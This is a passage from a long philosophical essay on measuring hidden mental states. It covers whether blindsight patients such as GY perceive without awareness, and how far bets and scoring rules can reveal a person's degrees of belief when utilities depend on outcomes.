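The best-known evidence for perception without awareness comes from blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond accurately to stimuli they say they cannot see. The most studied patient, GY, lost almost all of this area in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He says that he has lost all vision to his right. Yet when experimenters make him choose, he can judge which way something moves on that side, in some conditions almost perfectly. The argument that he does this without awareness has four premises:

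1. GY discriminates stimuli in his blind field much better than chance.
2. He does so by deliberate choice and not by reflex.
3. He sincerely reports that he is not aware of the stimuli.
4. If someone sincerely reports no awareness of a stimulus, they are not aware of it.

It follows that people can deliberately tell apart stimuli they are not aware of. If so, we cannot determine how much a person consciously sees from their performance alone.

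In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips rejects the fourth premise. He argues that GY has weak and unusual conscious vision but denies seeing because his criterion is very cautious. GY would then be like David on the first or second interpretation. GY's measured criterion was about 2 for yes-or-no questions and about 0 when he chose between two intervals.

GY's reports also change with the question. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright spot at many places in his blind field. He hardly responded outside a small area served by surviving cortex when told to press a key if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of the field when told to press if he was aware of something. In another experiment, he knew where a black disc might appear and chose the correct interval on 97% or 98% of trials at two locations. He reported awareness on more than 60% of those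 trials and said he was "seeing a lot". Phillips adds that his own account is simpler because it needs only one visual signal and a criterion, while the usual account needs both a conscious and an unconscious signal.

The change of wording is good evidence that "I didn't see it" does not always mean "I experienced nothing". But being aware that something appeared is not the same as being aware of its tilt or direction. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that GY may have some experiences in his blind field, but doubt that those experiences explain his choices. He might notice a side effect of visual processing, such as his own eye movement, and learn that it means a stimulus has appeared. That would justify saying "aware", but he couldn't use it to work out which way the stimulus tilted.

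Michel and Lau also cite SL, a patient whom Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested on several visual features in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*. SL performed at chance in four of five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, so her reports of awareness are weak evidence of whether she had access to the feature she was judging. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reached a conclusion closer to Phillips's with another patient, GR. They found the usual signs of blindsight in two experiments, but a third suggested that GR's discrimination did not come from unconscious vision.

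### Same accuracy, different reports

In 2011, Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli on GY's sighted side until he discriminated them no better than those on his blind side. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and only 3% on the blind side. Michel and Lau treat this as the central evidence, because general caution or tiredness would have affected his reports on both sides.

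Phillips replies that equal accuracy doesn't require equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, and a driver who cannot recognise shapes can tell just as accurately from its colour. If GY has strange experiences in his blind field, he may reasonably use a stricter criterion for calling them visual. Michel and Lau consider this explanation ad hoc unless Phillips can say what else the difference in experience changes. They note that people are usually poor at keeping different criteria for different places, and that GY's reported awareness can also vary within his blind field without a matching change in task performance.

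Researchers also disagree about how the two kinds of task are related. Under the standard theory, d′ should be √2 (about 1.4) times as large when people choose between two intervals as when they answer yes or no. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) treats a departure from this ratio as a way to recognise blindsight-like behaviour if researchers manage to induce it in healthy people. GY's results fit the ratio for moving stimuli, but his yes-or-no d′ for stationary stimuli was too low to fit. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar mismatch in two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex, but not for near-threshold stimuli on the monkeys' unaffected side.

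The gap suggests that some information can guide a forced choice but not a conscious report, though a criterion that varies from trial to trial would also produce it. If the standard deviation of David's criterion equalled that of his internal noise, his yes-or-no d′ would appear to be 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. His choices between two intervals would not change, because they need no criterion. Phillips favours this explanation for GY. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should vary for stationary stimuli and not for moving ones. They suggest that GY often consciously sees the movement, which helps him keep a steady criterion, whereas he has no experience to guide him when the stimuli are stationary.

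So both sides can accept a cautious, unstable criterion, but they disagree about what happens below it. Michel and Lau propose a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which a person has no experience of the stimulus, whatever they decide to say. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but we don't usually have faint experiences of elephants. Michel and Lau cite experiments in which changing the activity of visual neurons in mice moved the measured criterion with little effect on sensitivity. The experimenters changed the activity unpredictably from one presentation to the next, probably too fast for the mice to adjust how they decided.

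Those experiments support the claim that a criterion measured from behaviour can have a perceptual source, but they don't show that a stimulus below the criterion produces no experience. Phillips doubts that we need a perceptual criterion, and thinks that the effect of instructions on blindsight patients points to a response criterion. Hit and false-alarm rates can't be used to distinguish a perceptual criterion from a response criterion, as Witt and colleagues showed for ordinary perceptual biases.

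### Betting after a decision

If reports of awareness depend on a criterion, researchers might ask people to risk money instead. In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) had people make a decision and then bet on whether it was correct. Someone who is aware of having the right answer should bet high. GY was right on 70% of trials in a yes-or-no detection task, but placed the advantageous bet only 48% of the time. Persaud and colleagues concluded that he was not aware that his decisions were correct.

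Bets reflect how people feel about losing money as well as how confident they are. Suppose a person can bet one token or two, winning the stake if right and losing it if wrong. Someone who is 70% sure should bet two, because that gains 0.8 tokens on average and betting one gains 0.4. But if a loss bothers them 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases them, they will bet two only when they are more than about 71% sure. At 70% they will bet one, even if they are fully aware of the stimulus and know how likely they are to be right. Fleming and Dolan (2010) examine this problem in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*.

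Successful betting is also hard to interpret. Anyone who is right more than half the time can maximise their average winnings by always betting two tokens, without knowing which of their answers are right. Phillips therefore argues that people can earn the optimal amount with no insight into individual decisions.

The experiment that equalised GY's accuracy on both sides avoids part of the problem. GY could bet on his answer or take a 50:50 gamble instead. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) reports that his bets correlated with his accuracy at 0.52 on the sighted side and only 0.30 on the blind side. Greater fear of loss on the blind side can't explain this difference, because he bet on his answer about as often on both sides. He seems to have known that he was doing fairly well on the blind side, but was worse at telling which of his answers there were right.

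A correlation of 0.30 is still above zero, which is consistent with Phillips's view that GY has some awareness there. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) makes a related criticism of the 2007 analysis, whose statistical test could not account for bets that depended partly on accuracy. Seth's more basic objection, in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*, is that a bet concerns whether a decision was right, and a person could have a visual experience without being able to judge that.

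### Choosing which judgement to bet on

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) removed the choice between high and low stakes. On each trial, people viewed two intervals of flickering visual noise, one of which also contained a striped patch, tilted left or right, for at most about 40 milliseconds. They judged the tilt in both intervals and chose which judgement to bet on. Because they had to bet on one of the two, a general reluctance to bet could not affect the result, as in other forced choices.

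Nobody can judge the tilt better than chance in the interval without a patch, so an observer who perceived the tilt without awareness would judge it correctly more than 50% of the time but bet on each interval equally often. All nine observers, who each completed 2,600 trials, could instead bet better than chance as soon as they could judge the tilt. The results were similar when three of them repeated the experiment with feedback, knowing that one interval was empty.

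When observers judged the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the interval with the patch only 68.6% of the time on average. A simulated ideal observer also showed a gap, because judging the tilt involves the noise in one interval, while choosing a bet involves the noise in both. The gap therefore need not mean that awareness lagged behind performance. The ideal model explained about 57% of the variation in the data. Adding noise to the simulated bets lowered this figure, but only to 54% at the highest level tested, and the smallest amount made almost no difference. The results are strong evidence against a complete separation of choice and confidence, but weaker evidence against a slight loss of information between them.

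Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, shares the conclusion but questions the method. Observers could do well by betting on whichever interval seemed to contain a patch, without judging how likely their tilt answer was to be right. Earlier studies had found that detecting a faint stimulus and identifying it usually go together. Berger and Mylopoulos suggest that an unconscious perception might cause a non-visual hunch that guides the bet. Peters and Lau got similar results when they asked people which interval looked more visible, but people might describe a hunch as something they saw. Phillips regards the hunch explanation as coherent but needlessly complicated.

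So if a person discriminates well but bets at random, that is evidence that they can't use what guides their choices to judge their own performance. Betting well shows that they can use some such information, but not that they saw the tilt. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* used the task with other stimuli to test whether people could tell which way two line segments were misaligned without being aware of the misalignment. It found signs of unconscious perception for unmasked stimuli lasting 1.15 milliseconds or less. Models with degraded access to the evidence also predicted the data slightly better than an ideal observer did, but the comparison was inconclusive.

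### How well confidence tracks accuracy

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their mistakes. One measure of it is meta-d′, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines as the d′ we would expect from the confidence ratings alone if an ideal observer had produced them. Meta-d′ is on the same scale as d′, so we can compare how much information a person uses in their choices with how much they use in their confidence ratings.

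The people in this table all have a d′ of 1.5, no bias towards either answer, and an accuracy of 77%. They all express high confidence in 65% of their correct answers.

| High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 29% | 1.5 |
| 65% | 48% | 0.75 |
| 65% | 65% | 0 |

The person in the top row uses all the information behind their choices when rating confidence. The person in the bottom row is just as accurate but can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Meta-d′ measures how well someone can tell these apart, separately from how confident they generally feel. Counting high bets mixes the two.

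A low meta-d′ can have several causes. The person may forget some of the evidence before rating their confidence, new noise may enter after the decision, or their standard for "high confidence" may vary. People with normal vision also fall short of the ideal, so a shortfall doesn't imply that the perception was unconscious. Since meta-d′ requires only answers and confidence ratings, researchers can also calculate it for an AI system. A high value would show that the system's confidence tracks its accuracy, but wouldn't establish whether the system experiences anything.

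Inferring experience from confidence requires an additional premise connecting the two. *Deflating inflation* criticises a signal detection account of blindsight for assuming this connection without argument. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* associates awareness with better access to one's own accuracy, but finds the evidence incomplete. In one experiment it discusses, adding motion evidence that people weren't aware of improved their decisions without detectably improving their metacognitive sensitivity. But the experiment didn't compare equally strong conscious and unconscious evidence.

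### Recent work on removing the criterion

Some researchers ask people to rate how clearly they saw something, instead of asking whether they saw it. The perceptual awareness scale has four levels, from no experience to a clear experience. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear in studies that use such scales, because patients report weak experiences that a yes-or-no question would miss.

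Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025) warn in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* that people also apply criteria when they rate their experience on a scale. They used unpleasant sounds and loss of money to change how readily people chose each rating. Suppose that in 100 trials, a person has no experience of the stimulus in 40 and answers 20 of these correctly. They have a weak experience in 30 and answer 24 correctly, and a clear experience in 30 and answer all of them correctly. If they report weak experiences as "seen", they are correct in 50% of "unseen" trials and 90% of "seen" trials. If they report weak experiences as "unseen", these figures rise to 63% and 100%. The change in criterion makes both unconscious and conscious processing look more effective, though the person's experiences are the same.

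In *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'*, Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) reply that researchers already knew context affects such ratings and did not see this as a reason to abandon them. In *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'*, Fahrenfort and colleagues agree that this effect was known. But they maintain that the paired errors are a new finding, and that their manipulations were no more extreme than the differences that arise naturally between experiments.

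Reproduction tasks, which Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues used for clearly visible lines, might avoid rating scales. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* extends these tasks to dim stimuli, with 505 participants. Its model separates whether a person reproduces anything from how much contrast they reproduce. Base rates and payoffs affected whether people reproduced anything, while cues that directed attention affected the contrast. Mixing in trials where people reported whether a stimulus was present also introduced response biases into the reproductions. The study treats the decision to reproduce anything as non-perceptual, which is reasonable for changes caused by payoffs. But if Michel and Lau are right about a perceptual criterion, a person might also reproduce nothing because they experienced nothing.

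*New methods, old questions* identifies a limitation that remains even in tasks that largely avoid response bias, such as choosing between two judgements. A person may be aware of some aspect of a stimulus, such as a flicker, without being aware of the feature they have to judge. Researchers could ask about that feature directly, but the answer would again depend on what the person counts as seeing it.

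A learned human model trained on Clara's choices between two intervals would predict David's equally well, but that would not show whether David experiences the patches. A model trained on his yes-or-no answers would learn his criterion, and one trained on his confidence ratings could learn his meta-d′. Whether matching either measure would show that the model represents his experience depends on how those responses relate to experience, which researchers dispute. Phillips would expect David to have weak experiences of patches he calls unseen, and Michel and Lau would allow that he may have none, but all three could accept every prediction the model makes.

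## Recovering degrees of belief from bets

Decision theorists have long used bets to measure how strongly a person believes something. Suppose someone will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow. We can safely infer that they think rain is 60% likely only if a dollar is worth as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one, and we may not be able to tell from their bets whether it is.

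### From preferences to probabilities

In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti equated a person's probability for an event with the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone whose prices break the laws of probability can be exploited. If they value a ticket on rain at 60 cents and a ticket on no rain at 50 cents, they will pay $1.10 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so they lose 10 cents whatever the weather. Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that de Finetti's method identifies people's beliefs only if they are risk-neutral, meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to them however many they already have.

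In an essay published in 1931, Frank Ramsey avoided this assumption by measuring utilities as well. He started from an "ethically neutral" event, which the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a bicycle, but doesn't mind whether they get the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails or the other way round. Then they assign heads a probability of one half.

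The coin then gives a scale for utilities. Let the holiday be worth 1 and getting nothing be worth 0. If the person is indifferent between the bicycle and a coin flip that gives the holiday or nothing, the bicycle is worth 0.5. If they are indifferent between a camera and a coin flip that gives the holiday or the bicycle, the camera is worth 0.75. If they are also indifferent between the camera and a bet that gives the holiday if it rains and nothing otherwise, their degree of belief in rain is 0.75.

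Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from a person's preferences among all possible bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows is taken to think rain more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires them to rank events in the same order whatever the prize. Another requires that if they prefer one prize to another, they still prefer it when both depend on the same event, unless they treat that event as impossible. Savage also assumes that the person can divide the possibilities into events as improbable as we like, which lets us turn the ranking into numbers. Suppose a fair draw picks one of 1,000 tickets. If the person would rather bet on rain than on 599 of the tickets, but would rather bet on 601 tickets than on rain, their probability for rain is about 0.6.

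Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the full set of axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, with a single probability for each event, but the probability is unique only if we also assume that a prize has the same utility whichever event occurs. Without that assumption, we can describe the same preferences using different probabilities and utilities that depend on the event. Ramsey's method needs the same assumption, as Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Being willing to swap the prizes on heads and tails implies a probability of one half only if the prizes are worth as much on heads as on tails.

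### Betting on a husband's recovery

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) adapts a standard example in which the assumption fails. A man is completely paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. Researchers want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. She loves him, and extra money would be worth more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her.

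Suppose her degree of belief in his recovery is 0.5, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers. She can buy a ticket that pays $1 if he does. At a price of p dollars, she gains 1 − p if he recovers and loses p if he doesn't. The sums are small, so we can treat the value of a dollar as constant within each outcome. She is indifferent when her expected gain equals her expected loss:

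0.5 × 2 × (1 − p) = 0.5 × 1 × p

This gives p = 2/3, or about 67 cents. A woman who thinks recovery has a probability of 2/3, and values money equally in both cases, would be indifferent at the same price. As with Ana and Ben, the price depends only on a product, here the odds of recovery times the relative value of money, so many other combinations give the same price.

| Degree of belief in recovery | Odds of recovery | Value of $1 if he recovers, relative to if he doesn't | Product |
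|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 18 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 67% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |

The price changes because an extra dollar is worth more to her in one outcome than in the other. Her wanting him to recover would not change the price by itself, because if his recovery made her happier by a fixed amount, she would get that happiness with or without the ticket.

The researchers could distinguish Ana from Ben by telling them both how many clips showed misses. But if they told the wife her husband's chance of recovery, they would replace the belief they wanted to measure.

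### The general argument

The example works for any number of outcomes and for every possible bet on them. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane set out the problem in 1990, and Edi Karni has pressed it in a series of papers. Let P(s) be the person's probability for outcome s, and uₛ(x) the utility of prize x in that outcome. Choose any other probabilities Q(s) that give each of these outcomes some chance, and multiply the utilities in each outcome by P(s)/Q(s). Then

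Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × uₛ(x) = P(s) × uₛ(x)

Every bet has the same expected utility as before, so the two descriptions are observationally equivalent, however many bets on these outcomes we observe.

Assuming constant utility doesn't determine a person's probabilities either, because we still have to decide what has constant utility. Baccelli gives a version of an example by Schervish and colleagues that involves two currencies. Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will be worth either one euro or two, and that someone is indifferent between receiving €10 if it is worth one and €10 if it is worth two. If euros have constant utility, this person gives each exchange rate a probability of 1/2. But they will also be indifferent between $20 if a dollar is worth one euro and $10 if it is worth two, since both are worth €20. If dollars have constant utility, the person gives the first exchange rate a probability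 of 1/3. Both sets of choices can satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

The algebra is sound, so rejecting the conclusion requires rejecting a premise. The argument assumes that the person maximises expected utility, that we observe only their bets on these outcomes, and that the value of a prize could vary with the outcome. The last assumption seems the easiest to test, because some variations do show up in choices. Baccelli examines four such variations using the case of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to infer it from his bets. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x for him.

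| How her death would affect him | Utility of x dollars if she dies | What Savage's method gives |
|---|---|---|
| He would take fewer risks | √x | No consistent ranking of events |
| He would give up worldly things | −x | An impossible event ranks as likelier than her death |
| Nothing would matter to him | The same for every x | A probability of 0 for her death |
| He would enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | A probability of 1/3 for her death, if he really thinks it is 1/2 |

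An observer could notice that the cautious husband's choices are inconsistent. Suppose he thinks his wife has a 50% chance of dying and a 10% chance of living while he wins a raffle. He would rather stake a $100 prize on the 10% event (expected utility 0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). But he would rather stake a $9 prize on her death (0.5 × √9 = 1.5) than on the 10% event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). This breaks the axiom that the ranking of events shouldn't depend on the prize. The ascetic husband breaks the axiom about preferring the same prizes whatever happens. The husband to whom nothing would matter and the one who would enjoy everything half as much satisfy all the axioms, but Savage's method still gets their beliefs wrong, so satisfying the axioms is not evidence that utility is constant.

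Savage replied by describing the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies" count as different prizes. The method then requires people to have preferences about impossible bets, such as one that delivers "$50 and she lives" if she dies. Tsakas quotes a letter to the economist Robert Aumann in which Savage called the problem serious but said "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

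Another defence of assuming constant utility is that it is simpler. That might justify the assumption if it were only an approximation that made predictions easier, but Baccelli points out that it makes no difference to the predictions in these cases, and that insurance economists routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health. Tsakas accepts that assuming constant utility does no harm if the only aim is to predict the wife's insurance purchases. The assumption matters when someone uses the inferred probability for something else, as Mrs Smith would if she relied on it to decide whether to have the operation.

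Constant utility is a reasonable assumption when people have no stake in the outcome apart from the bet. Hardly anyone would otherwise care which bingo cage an experimenter picked, so choices in the experiments Mu and colleagues reanalysed are much better evidence of belief than a wife's bets on her husband's health.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Researchers often ask people to state a probability and pay them according to its accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people maximise their expected payment by stating their true degree of belief. The most popular is the quadratic rule. For a stated probability r, one version pays 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't.

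Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting 70%, which gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other report gives a higher one. Reporting 90%, for example, gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25.

But a rule that makes honesty pay best in dollars needn't make it best for the person. The wife gives recovery a probability of 0.5, but a dollar lost if he recovers matters twice as much to her. She therefore minimises

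0.5 × 2 × (1 − r)² + 0.5 × 1 × r²

The minimum is at r = 2/3, so she reports 67%, the same number her ticket price implied. In general, the odds she reports are her true odds multiplied by the relative value of money. Tsakas shows that nearly all the usual payment schemes have this flaw, because choosing a report amounts to choosing a bet from a menu. Schemes that pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, instead of in money, remove the distortion from risk aversion but not the one from outcomes that change what the prize is worth.

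This could lead researchers to misread disagreements. Suppose two voters support opposing candidates in an election. Both give each candidate a 50% chance of winning, but each values money twice as much if their own candidate wins. Under the quadratic rule, one reports 67% for the first candidate and the other reports 33%. A researcher might conclude that both are thinking wishfully, although they agree about the odds. Such distortions may explain part of the gap between partisans' stated beliefs, but Tsakas doesn't estimate how much.

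### Letting the person influence the outcome

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed studying bets whose outcome the bettor can affect. For example, an archer who will win $100 for hitting a target aims at it, but may deliberately miss if the $100 is for missing. This limits how far we can redescribe the archer's beliefs, though it also seems to make them harder to measure.

Suppose the archer has a 70% chance of hitting when trying to hit, and a 10% chance when trying to miss. We start with a description in which money has constant utility, and ask whether another would fit. It would multiply the probability of a hit by some number a and the probability of a miss by some number b, and change the utilities to compensate. Both sets of probabilities must still add up to 1:

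0.7a + 0.3b = 1

0.1a + 0.9b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so there is no alternative description. A single fixed belief of 0.5 would give only one equation, 0.5a + 0.5b = 1, which has many solutions. One of them, a = 4/3 and b = 2/3, turns the belief of 0.5 into one of 2/3.

Baccelli proves a general version of this result. It requires the person to have as many independent ways of shifting the probabilities as there are outcomes. It also assumes that shifting them is no more burdensome for the person in one direction than in another, and that the value of money in an outcome doesn't depend on which bet they took. The method still doesn't work for the wife, because she can't affect whether her husband recovers.

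The same proof covers some people who have no influence but don't maximise expected utility. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%, and judges every bet by the worst probability in that range, which is 40% for a bet on rain and 60% for a bet against it. These two probabilities again give two equations whose only solution is a = b = 1. So it can be easier to recover the beliefs of people who depart from expected utility than of those who follow it. However, the range may partly reflect a dislike of uncertainty, so the number we recover may not measure belief alone.

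### Asking about something else

Tsakas's solution is to ask the wife about a related fact, which he calls a proxy. Suppose her husband joins a trial of a new drug, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. She knows these chances but not which he gets. The researchers ask her two questions, and pay her for accuracy on whichever one turns out to apply:

- If he recovers, how likely is it that he got the drug?
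- If he remains paralysed, how likely is it that he got the drug?

Her answer to the first question earns money only if he recovers. In that case, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo, so she has no reason to distort her answer. The same reasoning applies to the second question, which earns her money only if he remains paralysed.

Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. Since the overall chance of the drug is 50%, her probability that he recovers in the trial, q, must satisfy 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.25. If he recovers, she thinks there is a 20% chance that he had the placebo, so her probability that he has the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Half of all patients get the placebo, so her probability of recovery without the drug, which the researchers wanted to know, is 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

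This works only if she doesn't care which treatment he had, once she knows how he is. That would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must also accept the stated 50% chance and think that a placebo leaves his prospects unchanged. Tsakas acknowledges that researchers can't verify any of these assumptions from her choices. They can check only that her two answers differ, which the method also requires. He compares the approach to instrumental variables in economics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another.

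The comparison also suggests a weakness, since instrumental variables give unreliable estimates when they are weakly related to the variable of interest. If the wife thinks the drug barely helps, she might answer 52% and 49%, which implies a 32% chance of recovery on the placebo. If she slipped by one percentage point and gave 48% as her second answer, the implied chance would rise to 48%. With her original answers, a five-point change from 80% to 75% moves the result only from 10% to about 14%. Researchers therefore need a proxy that she thinks is strongly related to recovery.

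They can make one if no suitable trial exists. They collect predictions from several experts and put a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis. Then they add meaningless balls, half green and half red. They draw a ball and tell the wife its colour and what share of the balls of that colour are real predictions. They then ask her how likely it is that this ball was a real prediction if her husband recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. The same procedure could measure partisans' beliefs about an election. But people may find these conditional questions difficult, and the calculation assumes that they reason consistently with the laws of probability.

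### Comparing outcomes that nobody can choose

Karni and David Schmeidler developed a more direct way of measuring how the value of money varies between outcomes. Suppose researchers ask the wife to imagine that recovery has a probability of exactly 50%, and to choose between an extra $100 if he recovers and an extra $200 if he doesn't. If she is indifferent, and each extra dollar has the same value within an outcome, a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers. Her ticket price implied odds of 2 that he would recover. Dividing those odds by 2 gives odds of 1, which matches her true belief of 50%.

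The full method also asks people to compare combinations of a prize and an outcome, such as "$100 and he recovers" with "$0 and he remains paralysed". Karni and Schmeidler (2016) show in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* how to derive a subjective probability from two sets of preferences, one about bets and the other about lotteries over these combinations. Both sets must follow the rules of expected utility and agree with each other about prizes within each outcome.

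Nobody can choose whether their husband recovers or stays paralyzed, so some of these preferences aren't even hypothetical choices. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs information of this kind when the person can't influence the outcome, and concludes that choices alone don't reveal beliefs. Tsakas's later method uses only the wife's answers about ordinary bets, and it makes the outside assumptions more plausible. But it still needs assumptions about what she cares about to infer her belief, and her bets can't confirm them.

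### When utilities are constant but data are limited

Beliefs can be hard to recover even when the value of a prize doesn't depend on the outcome. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied this by testing parameter recovery with simulated decision-makers. Each option can lead to several consequences, with utilities from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The simulated agent forms beliefs about the consequences from the option's features. Its choices follow the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips, extended to any number of options and with an added parameter α:

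P(r) = exp(αV(r)) / Σ exp(αV(j))

Here V is expected utility, the sum runs over the available options, and α measures how closely choices follow expected utility. If one of two options has an expected utility 0.2 higher than the other, the agent picks it 50% of the time when α is 0, 73% when α is 5 and 98% when α is 20.

The choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through V. Suppose an option leads either to the best consequence, which has utility 1, or to a middling one. If the best consequence has probability 0.2 and the middling one has utility 0.5, the option's expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. It is also 0.6 if the probability is 0.5 and the utility is 0.2. Other options with the same consequences can help separate these possibilities, but the agent's beliefs about those options are also unknown.

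In 50 simulated data sets, the 90% interval for α contained the true value 45 times, as expected. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were much less precise, and their errors were correlated. So an observer could learn how consistently the agent maximised expected utility without learning much about what it believed or wanted. The estimates of α may be less accurate with a different set of options or different assumptions about likely parameter values. The intervals for α were also much wider for agents with a high α.

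Helzner then added choices between lotteries with stated probabilities, which don't depend on the agent's beliefs. With enough varied lotteries and unlimited data, such choices would determine the utilities exactly. But at a realistic sample size, they made the intervals for the utilities less than 1% narrower than the same number of choices without stated probabilities did. The beliefs might remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data if there are too few different options. With three consequences and five features, for example, the belief part of the model has ten free parameters, and determining them would take at least 11 options.

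A common check on such models would not have revealed the problem. The check simulates data from many parameter values and tests whether the intervals estimated for each parameter contain the true value as often as they should. The model passed for beliefs and utilities, because intervals can contain the true value at the right rate even when the data are so uninformative that the intervals are wide.

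### What there is to recover

A simulated agent has a true degree of belief because the researcher put it there. Realists about belief think the wife has one too, as a hidden state that her choices measure imperfectly. Tsakas explicitly assumes this. On the realist view, recovering her belief means finding the number that matches this state. If her degree of belief is 0.5, then an estimate of 2/3 is wrong, even if it fits every bet she could make.

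Interpretivists, including the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, hold that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of what the person does. An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together, assuming that the person is broadly rational, responds sensibly to evidence and wants intelligible things. Recovering a belief therefore means finding the best overall interpretation. If two interpretations fit everything about the person equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. Lewis also thought that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, so an interpretivist can accept that there is something inside the person to study.

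An interpretivist need not treat 0.5 and 2/3 as equally good descriptions of the wife's belief, because her bets aren't the only evidence. Perhaps her husband's doctors told her that half of such patients recover, and she repeats this figure to her friends. Her behaviour over the following months might also fit one belief better than the other. If she trusts the doctors and plainly wants to spend money with her husband, a belief of 0.5 explains her behaviour better than a belief of 2/3 combined with a strange indifference to whether he is there to spend it with her.

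Some decision theorists define a degree of belief more narrowly, as the probability in a chosen representation of a person's preferences. If they choose the representation with constant utility, the wife's degree of belief is 2/3 by definition, so that figure cannot be mistaken. But then the person betting on exchange rates has a degree of belief of 1/2 if we count in euros and 1/3 if we count in dollars. Either number is acceptable for predicting bets, but an adviser who wanted to know how likely this person thought each exchange rate was would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

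Suppose a learned human model predicts all of the wife's bets and labels her degree of belief as 2/3. A realist would call the label false if her hidden state is 0.5. An interpretivist would reject it if another description made better sense of her life as a whole. They would disagree about the label only if nothing she said, did or would do supported one number over the other. The realist would then say that the model might still be wrong, while the interpretivist would deny that any further fact could make it wrong.

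## Separating prior beliefs from sensory noise and costs

People have many expectations that they would struggle to put into numbers or bet on, such as how far a robot hand usually stops from a ball. These expectations still influence what people report seeing, especially when the view is poor. Researchers can try to recover a person's prior by comparing their judgements of clear and unclear stimuli, but those judgements also depend on how bad each kind of error would be.

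### The Bayesian observer

A Bayesian observer is a model of someone who combines a noisy measurement with a prior, then gives the response with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an evaluator, Elena, estimates the gap between hand and ball in centimetres. Watching a clip gives her a measurement m, which varies around the true gap with standard deviation σ. Her prior for the gap is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If the cost of an error is proportional to its square, her best response is a weighted average:

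estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × μ₀, where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

If σ₀ is 2 and σ is 1, the weight w is 4/5, or 0.8. If Elena expects a gap of 10 centimetres and measures 15, she reports 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 14. With less noise, w would be closer to 1 and her prior would matter less. *A neural circuit model for human sensorimotor timing* describes the same pattern in experiments where people reproduce time intervals. Their answers are biased towards the average interval, but less so when the measurements are more reliable.

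Costs can also shift the response. If someone thinks underestimating a gap is worse than overestimating it, because underestimates lead to approving misses, they should report a gap slightly larger than the weighted average.

### Two explanations of the same estimates

Another evaluator, Farid, expects gaps of only 5 centimetres but adds 1 centimetre to be safe. He reports 0.8m + 1 + 1, which equals Elena's 0.8m + 2. By plotting their reports against the true gaps, researchers could find the weight (the slope of the line) and the offset of 2, but they couldn't tell how much of the offset comes from the prior, even with more clips of the same quality.

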